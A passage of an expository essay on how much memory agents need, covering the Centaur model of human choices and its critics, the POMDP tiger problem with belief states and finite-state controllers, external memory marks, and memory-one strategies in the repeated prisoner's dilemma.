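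The two traditional theories, Bayesian inference and reinforcement learning, predict different responses to repeated failures. Suppose a Bayesian monkey chooses left and gets nothing. This outcome has probability 0.3 if left is the better option and 0.7 if right is, so the monkey multiplies its odds in favour of left by 3/7. A reward on the right would have the same effect, so repeated failures on the left produce a strong preference for right. In reinforcement learning, repeated failures only reduce the preference for left until the animal is indifferent. The network fitted to one monkey's choices moved towards indifference after failures, as reinforcement learning predicts.

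The networks also showed patterns that none of the standard models contained. In the two-unit network for a monkey, the value of an option that had just failed drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues added this drift, which can be written as a one-line rule, to an ordinary reinforcement-learning model. The new model outperformed the version with drift towards zero and performed almost as well as the network.

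### A language model that takes the whole transcript

The opposite approach is to use one very large model for everybody and give it the full history. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built such a model, called Centaur. Its input is a plain-English transcript of the experiment so far: the instructions, what the participant saw and chose, and what happened next. Its output is a probability for each possible next choice. In the terms used for the thermostat, Centaur is a history mapping, computed by a network instead of stored as a table.

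To train Centaur, Binz and colleagues transcribed 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, into a dataset named Psych-101. They started from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They kept those parameters fixed and trained only additional ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number, to predict the participants' choices.

On participants it had not been trained on, Centaur scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. So Centaur typically gave the choice a participant actually made a probability of about 0.64, and the specialised models about 0.57. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model.

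The comparison favours Centaur in one respect. Binz and colleagues wanted to predict people the models had never seen, so they fitted each specialised model with a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists normally fit such models to each person separately. Centaur can pick up a participant's habits from the transcript, while a specialised model whose learning rate is fixed at the group's value cannot.

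Centaur also did well on some new tasks. Its training data included experiments with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. In a three-machine experiment it scored 0.42, where lower is better. A specialised model carried over from the two-machine task scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 expected from guessing. Centaur also did better than Llama in an experiment on logical reasoning, a subject that Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data.

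### Running Centaur on its own choices

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating their behaviour over a whole experiment. Suppose a participant repeats the previous choice on 90 per cent of trials. A model that always gives repetition a probability of 0.9 has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.33 nats per trial, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss, even though it ignores rewards. In a simulation, the same model would switch about once every ten trials, regardless of which option was being rewarded. Errors can also accumulate in a simulation because the model's own choices become the history, whereas in prediction the history is updated with the participant's real choice after every trial.

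Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran Centaur in this way. In one task, the first option was rewarded 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, and after 50 trials the odds swapped. People and animals usually switch within several trials. Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it kept choosing the first option to the end. Llama, which was worse at predicting choices in this task, behaved more naturally when it generated its own. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

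Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations with better results. In the horizon task, where people choose between two slot machines either once or six times, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. Centaur also sought information about the less familiar machine about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but found that Centaur did not respond as people do to the number of choices remaining. Both results could be right, because a model might explore as much as people do overall without exploring more when it has more choices left to benefit from what it learns. But the task was designed to measure this effect of the remaining choices, so the second result matters more for anyone who wants to use Centaur in place of participants.

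### What Centaur's predictions depend on

Other critics suspect that Centaur ignores the task and only continues patterns in the choices. Xie and Zhu made this case in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Liu and Ding removed parts of the transcript in four tasks. When only the participant's earlier choices remained, Centaur still beat the specialised models in two of the four tasks. They also replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur did worse than with the real instructions, but it still beat the specialised models in all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand instructions.

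The second test is weaker evidence against Centaur than it looks, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, not to follow the instructions. If the transcript shows a participant who plainly hasn't been answering "J" every time, the best prediction is that this will continue.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports a broader test with smaller models trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, the models kept 84 per cent of their advantage over chance when the instructions were removed. They did worse than chance when vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" replaced the feedback and the descriptions of what the participant saw. These models therefore need more than choice patterns to predict well. But a model with no useful information could still match chance by giving every option the same probability, so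 a score below chance suggests that the altered transcripts also impaired their predictions. Training a new model on choices alone would measure more cleanly how much the choices reveal.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects. Shuffling hardly changed the predictions, so the models treated histories that differed only in order as equivalent. In another, each offer depended on the participant's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. At least in these two cases, the models had learned which differences between histories did not matter for prediction.

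Model size mattered little for familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, if enough additional parameters were trained. Larger models did better on 18 experiments outside the training data, but only three of the 14 trained models beat the best ordinary language model in the study. This is evidence that these models depend heavily on having seen similar experiments.

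### Whether prediction explains anything

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that even perfect predictions would not give psychologists an explanation. They also object that Centaur lacks basic human limits. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, and that it could be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond.

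The result for digits follows from Centaur's access to the whole transcript, which means it never has to forget. A person has to hold the digits in memory, and the limit of about seven is evidence of how that memory works. Centaur could learn to imitate forgetting in experiments like those in its training data, but nothing would make it forget in an unfamiliar one. A state model with room for seven items would predict the limit in both kinds of experiment.

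Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur could be trained on data from imaginary people whose memories became easier to recall as time passed, which no serious theory of memory allows. They describe Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". Binz and colleagues had shown that Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy and an artificial agent's with only 35 per cent. This shows that the trained model is specific to people, but not that its design rules out any pattern of behaviour. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did. Orr and colleagues think it is an overreach to infer from such a match that the model could be realised in a brain.

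Binz and colleagues call Centaur a first step rather than a finished theory, and they showed how it could help to build one. In one example, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had approved them. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count approvals and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 182 and Centaur scored 73, so the choices contained a pattern that the rule did not capture. Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert had approved it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting approvals and following the best expert, which scored 72.

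The resulting model matches Centaur and can be stated in one sentence. Oh and Gobet recommend using models like Centaur in this way, to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable and measure theories against that estimate. The short rule provides the explanation, but without Centaur the researchers would not have known that the first rule left so much unexplained. The estimate is trustworthy only for experiments like those in the model's training data.

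### One participant, one transcript

Centaur carries no information about a participant from one experiment to the next. Psych-101 doesn't record whether the same person took part in two experiments, so someone who did would appear as two different people. A successor dataset, Psych-201, introduced in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), has 208,021 participants and often records details such as age and nationality, but Oh and Gobet point out that it still doesn't track individuals across tasks.

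*Cross-Centaur* (2026) uses a dataset in which the same people complete more than one task. The model receives a person's choices in one task and a description of another, and predicts what that person will do in the second. To succeed, it would have to identify something in the first set of choices that is specific to the person rather than the task, such as a general willingness to take risks. In a state model, that would be a part of the internal state that stays the same when the task changes.

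## Listening for a tiger behind a door

In the choice tasks, researchers inferred what a subject remembered from its choices. Research on planning instead asks what an agent needs to remember to do a given task well. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates this with an example. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the reward's door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point. It then hears a growl from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time and from the other side the rest of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the game continues.

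### The belief state

In a Markov decision process, an agent sees the state of the world and picks an action. The state and action determine the reward and the probability T(s, a, s′) of each next state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives an observation o instead of seeing the state. The probability of that observation, O(s′, a, o), depends on the action and the state that follows. The tiger problem has two states, three actions and two observations. Listening is an ordinary action, although it changes only what the agent knows.

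A belief state b gives a probability to each state of the world. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum predicts the next state from the old belief, O weights each possible state by how well it fits the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

In another of Kaelbling and colleagues' examples, a robot is in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the others look identical. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and the robot stays put if the move would take it off the end of the row. At first it is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, the probabilities become 10, 45 and 45 per cent. After another move east with the same result, they are 10, 16 and 74 per cent, so the robot has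 a good idea of where it is even though it has seen only identical squares.

For the tiger, the calculation is simpler because listening doesn't move it. Each growl on the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or 17/3, and each growl on the right divides them by the same number. Left and right growls therefore cancel, and the belief depends only on the lead, which is the number of extra growls on one side:

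| Lead | Probability that the tiger is on that side | Average payoff from opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

After one growl, for example, opening the other door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If the agent has only one decision left, it should open a door when doing so is worth more than −1, the reward for listening. *Convex Is Back* (2025) gives this condition as a formula: the probability that the tiger is behind the chosen door must be below (−1 − 10)/(−100 − 10) = 0.1.

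The agent needs to remember more than which side the tiger is more likely to be on. A second growl from the same side doesn't change which side is likelier, but opening the other door loses 6.5 on average after one growl and gains 6.7 after two.

### A controller with five states

When more decisions remain, information can be useful beyond the next step. With exactly two decisions left, the agent should always listen first. Even an agent that knew where the tiger was would gain nothing by opening a door immediately, since opening and then listening earns 10 − 1 = 9, and listening and then opening earns −1 + 10 = 9. An agent that is unsure can use the extra growl.

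When the game goes on indefinitely and later rewards count for somewhat less, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best policy is to listen until one side has a lead of two. A finite-state controller, which is a finite automaton that chooses actions, can do this without calculating any probabilities:

| State | Action | Next state after a growl on the left | Next state after a growl on the right |
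|---|---|---|---|
| even | listen | left by 1 | right by 1 |
| left by 1 | listen | left by 2 | even |
| right by 1 | listen | even | right by 2 |
| left by 2 | open right door | even | even |
| right by 2 | open left door | even | even |

The last two rows ignore the growl because, in this problem, the observation that follows an opened door is random.

Reaching a lead of two takes about 2.7 listens on average. Each round therefore earns about 6.7 − 2.7 = 4 points in 3.7 steps, or 1.1 points a step. Waiting for a lead of three earns about 5.2 points a round but takes 5.2 steps, which is only about 1 point a step. An agent that could play just one round and was in no hurry should wait for three.

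The sequences "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" lead to the same state, just as equivalent histories did in the smallest state model of the thermostat. But the controller needs only five states to carry out the policy, fewer than the number of beliefs it replaces, since the lead could in principle be any whole number and each lead has its own belief.

The amount of memory the agent needs depends on how reliable its observations are. If growls indicate the correct door only 65 per cent of the time, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should wait until it has heard the tiger five more times behind one door than behind the other. This requires a controller with eleven states. They know of no general limit on the size of the best controller for a problem of a given size, and for some problems no finite controller is optimal.

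### How the belief restores the Markov property

The growls alone do not have the Markov property. After a single growl on the left, the next is on the left with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. After two growls in a row on the left, that probability is 0.83. An observer who also knows the earlier growls therefore predicts the next one better than an observer who knows only the latest.

The belief state contains everything in the history that helps to predict the tiger's position, future growls and future rewards. Given the present belief and the next action, the history adds nothing to the prediction of the next belief, so the sequence of beliefs is Markov. The underlying world is also Markov, but its state is hidden from the agent. Because the agent can compute its belief from its own inputs and actions, it can plan as if it were in a fully observed world whose states are beliefs.

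Kaelbling and colleagues note that in that world the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing it is in a good state. This is harmless only if the beliefs come from a correct model. If the agent wrongly assumes that the growls are 99 per cent reliable, then after one growl it calculates an expected reward of 8.9 for opening the other door, so it opens that door and loses 6.5 on average.

An agent that has to learn how the world works can't calculate correct beliefs at the start. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* therefore gives a test that applies to any summary of the history, whether or not it consists of probabilities. A summary is enough for optimal action if it predicts both the expected reward of each action and its own next value as accurately as the full history does. The lead passes this test if the agent resets it after opening a door, but the last two growls fail. After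 "left, right, right", for example, the last two growls match, but the lead is only one, and opening the left door would lose 6.5 on average.

### What a reactive agent loses

A reactive mapping bases the action only on the latest growl, so it can't distinguish a first growl from a second, or a growl that follows listening from the random one that follows opening a door.

If a reactive agent always opens the door opposite the growl, every growl it uses after its first choice is random, so it loses an average of 45 a step. If it opens the right door after a growl on the left and listens otherwise, it will eventually hear a growl on the left wherever the tiger is. It therefore finds the tiger half the times it opens the door, and again loses an average of 45 each time. Choosing at random whether to open doesn't help either. Whatever probabilities the agent uses, it finds the reward at most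 85 per cent of the time when it opens a door after listening, so it loses at least 6.5 on average. When it opens a door straight after opening another, it loses an average of 45. Both are worse than listening, so the best reactive policy is to listen for ever, which scores −1 a step, compared with +1.1 for the five-state controller.

The gap can be arbitrarily large. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes a world with two states that look the same to the agent. In the first, action A earns R points and moves the agent to the second state. In the second, action B earns R and moves it back. If the agent takes the wrong action, it loses R and stays where it is. A reactive agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once and then loses R on every step. A reactive agent that chooses by coin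 toss averages zero. An agent with memory can alternate between A and B, which earns R on every step except perhaps the first.

Randomising can therefore be arbitrarily better than any fixed reactive mapping. One bit of memory, which records the agent's last action, can be arbitrarily better than both, even when the observations never change. Raising R is enough to make the losses large, so the example doesn't show that large losses are typical.

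Randomising would also help in the tiger problem if listening were perfectly reliable. An agent that responded to each growl by opening the opposite door with probability 0.1, and otherwise listened again, would lose an average of 0.45 a step, compared with 1 if it always listened. Nine-tenths of its openings would follow a listen and earn 10, while the rest would follow another opening and lose 45 on average. A controller that alternated between listening and opening the opposite door would do better, earning an average of 4.5 a step.

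In *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, Williams and Singh tested a method for learning random policies that use no memory. In one task, jobs of three types arrive at three servers, and the agent sees the type of each new job but not how busy the servers are. The best fixed mapping, which sends each job to the server designed for it, placed 87 per cent of jobs. The learned random policy placed 95 per cent, because it spread the load by sometimes sending a job to another server. In a grid world where many positions look alike, the random policy received a reward of 0.047 per step, compared with 0.024 for the best fixed mapping and 0.12 for a method with memory.

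Finding the best reactive policy can be hard, even though following one is easy. With 20 observations and 4 actions, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, fixed mappings from observations to actions. Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best one is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every such problem would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) proved that the search is still NP-hard for an agent that sees nothing and chooses every action using the same probabilities. If that agent must always take the same action, the search is easy, because one can try each action in turn.

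Allowing unlimited memory doesn't make the planner's task easier. Vlassis and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can solve the general problem exactly.

### Choosing what to remember

Because exact beliefs can require unlimited memory, a practical controller has to discard some information. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff, 2026) proves a lower limit on the loss of any controller with a given number of memory states. The proof relies on situations that require different actions but produce the same current observation. If there are more of these than the controller's memory can distinguish, it will inevitably make some mistakes.

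In one of their examples, an agent must name the position of an object that moves at random around a ring. At each step a sensor reports either the position or just the latest movement. The agent needs memory to answer only when the sensor reports just the movement, because it must then add the movement to a remembered position. With 16 positions and 8 memory states, even the best controller is wrong on half the steps where it gets only the movement.

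They also designed a method that stores one of a small number of representative beliefs, chosen partly to separate situations that would hurt performance if confused. They compared it with a window of recent observations that used the same amount of memory. On a spacecraft-docking problem with eight memory states, the method and a planner with the full belief both scored 32.9, while the window scored 0. On a simpler problem where the agent moves along a line, the window did almost as well as the full belief. On the hardest grid problem, the new method scored 0.60 with 16 memory states, compared with 2.08 for the full belief, so 16 states were too few for any of the methods they tried.

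A window of recent observations fails when something important happened long ago and nothing relevant has happened since, because newer observations displace the important one whether or not they matter. A controller can store one bit about that event for as long as necessary.

### Marks on the wall

An agent can also store information outside itself. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling compare this to tying a string around a finger or leaving a book by the door. They call it stigmergy, the biological term for the way insects' past work prompts their next actions. Their reactive agent has extra actions that set or clear bits, and it sees those bits along with its ordinary observation. With enough bits, the best reactive policy is optimal.

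In one of their tasks, a cart collects a load at one end of a track and delivers it to the other. In between, the cart can't see whether it is loaded, so it doesn't know which way to go. A single bit solves the problem. The cart sets it when it unloads, clears it when it loads, and reads it to choose a direction.

A reactive agent facing the tiger could act exactly as the five-state controller does, and earn the same, if it had two chalk bits that it could change while acting. The four possible marks would mean "just opened a door", "even", "left by 1" and "right by 1". If the agent sees "left by 1" and hears another growl on the left, it opens the right door and writes "just opened a door". When it sees that mark, it ignores the latest growl, listens again and writes "even". Each step depends only on the latest growl and the current mark.

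An agent with room for memory won't necessarily learn to use it, because the marks mean nothing until the agent has a consistent rule for writing and reading them. Peshkin and colleagues trained carts with two learning algorithms. On a track with five locations, most runs of both algorithms found the shortest solution, which takes nine steps, though some then got worse. When the researchers added a second loading point that led to a penalty, only one algorithm reliably learned a good policy.

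In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study worlds that have no special memory bits. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. If a reader always folds the corner of a page before closing a book, a folded corner guarantees that the page was once unfolded. They prove that any history containing an artifact has at least one observation that can be removed without losing information about the next observation.

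In experiments on a 13 × 13 grid, agents that reacted only to their current view searched for a goal, and some could see a path on the ground. Simple learners with fewer than 256 adjustable weights per action failed to reach the goal without a path but reached it reliably when the shortest path was visible. A learner with 16 weights and the path outperformed one with 64 weights and no path.

This is good evidence that a helpful environment can replace some of an agent's internal capacity, but weaker evidence that the environment served as its memory. The experimenters drew the shortest path, so it worked more like a signpost than a record of what the agent had done. Random paths and landmarks also helped some learners, perhaps by making places easier to tell apart. The closest test of memory used a fading trail the agent left as it moved. The trail generally improved performance, but it made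 up for a smaller capacity to a statistically significant degree at only one of the sizes tested.

### Where the agent ends

Whether the agent with the chalk is reactive depends on where we draw its boundary. If the wall is outside the agent, the agent is a reactive mapping in a world with eight states, since the tiger can be in two places and the wall can be marked in four ways. If the wall is inside, the agent is a controller with four memory states in a world with two states. Both descriptions predict the same growls, marks and openings. Peshkin and colleagues use both. They call the part that learns the "internal agent", and that part together with its memory the "entire agent".

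We can also move the boundary between agent and environment inwards. Kaelbling and colleagues divide their agent into a part that updates the belief and a part that uses the belief to choose an action. If we treat the first part as an instrument in the environment that displays "97 per cent left", the rest is a reactive agent that acts optimally. Displaying the last response did the same for Suppes's pigeons. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) points out that researchers can often choose whether a processing step belongs to the agent or the environment, and that basic quantities, such as the value of a situation, depend on this choice.

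Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on such choices. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. They call the choice of boundary arbitrary but leave open whether some principle, such as predictive power, could determine it.

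For some purposes we have good reasons to prefer one boundary. Suppose the agent moves to an identical pair of doors with a clean wall, and a second agent with the same rules takes its place. The second agent can read "left by 1" and carry on from there, while the first has to start again. As with the swapped thermostats, to predict well we have to track whatever stores the information, which here is the wall.

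## Players who remember one round of the prisoner's dilemma

In a repeated game, the other player, unlike the tiger, can react to what the agent has done in the past, so each player's memory is part of the other's environment. The best-studied case is the prisoner's dilemma, where two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players who meet only once will both defect. If they play many rounds, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

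A memory-one strategy depends only on the last round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so it is (1, 0, 1, 0). Win-stay, lose-shift repeats the player's own last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after 0 or 1, so it is (1, 0, 0, 1).

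If the input is the other player's last move, tit-for-tat is a reactive mapping. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) points out that win-stay, lose-shift is not a reactive mapping on that input. A player using it repeats its own last move if the other player cooperated and switches if the other player defected, so it has to remember one bit, its own last move. Suppes's rats had to learn the same rule, with the black card in place of cooperation and the white card in place of defection. If the input is instead the outcome of the whole round, both strategies are reactive mappings.

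### Two matrices

When both players use memory-one strategies, the probabilities for the next round depend only on the outcome of the last one, so the outcomes form a Markov chain with four states. The transition matrix and the Markov property both follow from the strategies, whereas researchers had to estimate the fruit fly's matrix and then test whether its actions had the Markov property.

Suppose that each player makes the opposite of the intended move 1 per cent of the time. Both then move as intended with probability 0.99² = 0.9801. The chance that one particular player errs and the other doesn't is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and the chance that both err is 0.0001. For two tit-for-tat players, the matrix is:

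| From / to | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| CD | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| DC | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| DD | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

For two players who use win-stay, lose-shift, it is:

| From / to | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| CD | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |
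| DC | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |
| DD | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The long-run share of each outcome must stay the same when we apply the matrix once more. Every column of the first matrix adds up to one, so a share of a quarter for each outcome meets this condition. Each tit-for-tat player cooperates in two of the four outcomes, and so cooperates half the time.

In the second matrix, every entry in the CD and DC columns is 0.0099, so each of those outcomes has a share of 0.0099. CC and DD together make up the remaining 0.9802. The share of CC is 0.9801 × 0.9802 + 0.0001 × 0.0198 = 0.9607. Each player also cooperates alone in 0.0099 of rounds, so the cooperation rate is about 97 per cent.

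The difference comes from what happens after a mistake. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until somebody makes another mistake, which is equally likely to lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. With win-stay, lose-shift, both players defect in the next round, then go back to cooperating because a payoff of 1 counts as a loss.

Two tit-for-tat players end up cooperating half the time even if mistakes are rare, but the rarer the mistakes, the longer this takes. If each player has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake each round, two players who start by cooperating have an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten rounds without one, so the long-run average is a poor estimate of how often they cooperate in a short game.

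Generous tit-for-tat is another remedy, and it doesn't require players to remember their own moves. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates and sometimes forgives a defection. If it forgives a third of defections, two such players also cooperate about 97 per cent of the time.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported the unexpected success of win-stay, lose-shift in evolutionary simulations, but this success depends on the payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every other round against a player who always tries to defect. With a 1 per cent error rate, the defector averages 2.985 per round, slightly more than the 2.951 that two win-stay, lose-shift players earn from each other. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were raised to 4, the two win-stay, lose-shift players would earn more than the defector.

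Each matrix describes a pair of players, much as the thermostat's matrix described the device together with the room. Replacing one player changes the matrix but not the other player's four probabilities. Two tit-for-tat players who begin by cooperating and make no mistakes produce the same record as two players who always cooperate, so nobody could tell from that record how the players would respond to a defection.

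### A longer memory against a shorter one

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player gains nothing from a longer memory against a fixed memory-one opponent, because for any longer-memory strategy, some memory-one strategy would give both players the same average payoffs.

Call the memory-one player X and the other Y. Let h be the outcome of the last round and k everything before it. The players move independently, and X ignores k, so the probability of moves x and y is

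P(x, y | h, k) = P(x | h) × P(y | h, k).

Now average over all the earlier histories k, in the proportions in which they occur before h:

P(x, y | h) = P(x | h) × Σₖ P(y | h, k) P(k | h).

The sum is how often Y makes move y after outcome h. It depends on h alone, so it defines a memory-one strategy. If Y switched to that strategy, each outcome would follow any given outcome as often as before. The long-run shares of the four outcomes and the average payoffs would therefore stay the same, provided the new chain has only one set of long-run shares.

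Suppose, for example, that Y plays tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row, against an X who tosses a fair coin every round. After X cooperates, Y always cooperates. If Y cooperated and X defected in the last round, Y defects only if X also defected in the round before, which happens a third of the time. If both defected in the last round, X must have defected in the round before, so Y defects again. The one-round strategy that replaces tit-for-two-tats therefore cooperates with probabilities (1, 2/3, 1, 0) after CC, CD, DC and DD, where Y's own move comes first. Both strategies cooperate in three-quarters of all rounds against X and get the same average payoff.

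A memory-one player can fix the other player's average score. With the usual payoffs, the strategy (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) fixes it at 2. Against an opponent who always cooperates, this strategy cooperates two-thirds of the time, so the opponent averages 3 × 2/3 = 2. Against one who always defects, it cooperates a quarter of the time, so the opponent averages 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2. Every other opponent also averages 2, however much it remembers. Press and Dyson call this a zero-determinant strategy, after the algebra used to derive it.

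Other strategies of this type are extortionate. One of them, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), guarantees that X's average exceeds 1 by three times as much as Y's does. Y does best by cooperating every time, which earns Y 1.91 and X 3.73. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, computer programs that played zero-determinant strategies against people enforced the predicted relation between the two scores.

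### What averaging hides

The theorem is about averages, so it doesn't imply that the memory-one replacement predicts what Y will do next. Suppose Y plays tit-for-two-tats, and in the last round Y cooperated and X defected. The replacement gives a 2/3 chance that Y will cooperate next, but someone who also knows the round before that can predict Y's move with certainty.

The replacement also depends on the opponent. A player who alternates between cooperating and defecting never defects twice in a row, so tit-for-two-tats always cooperates against that player, and its replacement is to cooperate always. Press and Dyson note that Y would have to play or simulate the game for long enough to find the right averages. There may be no single memory-one strategy that matches a longer-memory strategy against a whole population.

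Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, found that optimised strategies with longer memory could outperform memory-one strategies when there were several opponents. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a tournament in which 5 per cent of moves were flipped. The winner, DBS, was designed to allow for noise and scored 2.57 a turn, while an evolved machine with 16 states scored 2.52 and one with 4 states scored 2.39. The larger machine had trained with noise and the smaller one hadn't, so the number of states may not explain the gap between them. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

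In an evolving population, a strategy that beats its opponents may still die out. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, argue that zero-determinant strategies are unstable because a strategy that becomes common mostly plays against copies of itself. Two copies of the extortionate strategy above would each average only 1. Each copy forces its own average to exceed 1 by three times as much as the other's does, and both can do this only if both averages are exactly 1.

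The theorem also requires X's strategy to stay fixed. Press and Dyson prove separately that Y cannot escape by changing strategy quickly. But if X adjusts to how Y has behaved over the last thousand rounds, X no longer has a memory of one round. Y may then gain by refusing to cooperate with an extortionist in the hope of better terms later. If X's strategy is fixed, refusing only lowers Y's payoff.

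### Strategies as machines

Memory can be measured in rounds or in internal states, and the two measures can differ greatly. A strategy that uses the last two rounds needs 16 probabilities, one for each combination of outcomes, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such strategies are deterministic. One of these is tit-for-two-tats, which a finite automaton can play with only three states by tracking whether the other player has defected zero, one, or at least two times in a row. The grim strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, needs only two states. But if players make mistakes, a player who remembers only a fixed number of rounds can't play it, because a long enough run of mistakes can make recent play look like unbroken cooperation.

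In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) studied a game in which each player chooses a machine to play the prisoner's dilemma endlessly. Players care first about their average payoff, but between two machines that earn the same, they prefer the one with fewer states. In each round, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1.

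Mutual cooperation then breaks down. When two tit-for-tat machines cooperate from the start, neither uses its defecting state. Each player can save a state by switching to a machine that always cooperates, but the other player would do better to defect against that machine. Rubinstein compares unused threats with social institutions and human abilities that decay without regular use.

The players can still do better than constant defection by taking turns. In one solution, one player defects while the other cooperates, then they swap, so each averages a payoff of 1. A machine keeps defecting on its turn to defect until the other cooperates. This punishes an opponent that won't cooperate when it should, and it needs no extra state because the machine already uses its defecting state in every cycle.

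Rubinstein required each player's machine to remain optimal throughout the game. If the machines need to be optimal only at the start, cooperation is possible again. For example, both can defect in the first round and then cooperate, so the defecting state is used once. Rubinstein and Abreu used this weaker requirement in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1988). They proved that in symmetric games with two actions and tiny state costs, average equilibrium payoffs always lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma, one diagonal mixes mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and the other mixes the two outcomes in which one player defects alone.

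Rubinstein's result depends on his machines never making mistakes. With his payoffs and the 1 per cent error rate used above, two win-stay, lose-shift players average 1.94 each and regularly use both states. Neither player would want to give up a state, because always cooperating would average 0.51 against the same opponent and always defecting would average 1.49.

### When more memory helps cooperation

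Tit-for-two-tats copes well with mistakes. At a 1 per cent error rate, two players who use it cooperate about 99 per cent of the time, because each ignores a single defection. But it is easy to exploit. With the usual payoffs, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 4 points per round against it, while the tit-for-two-tats player averages 1.5.

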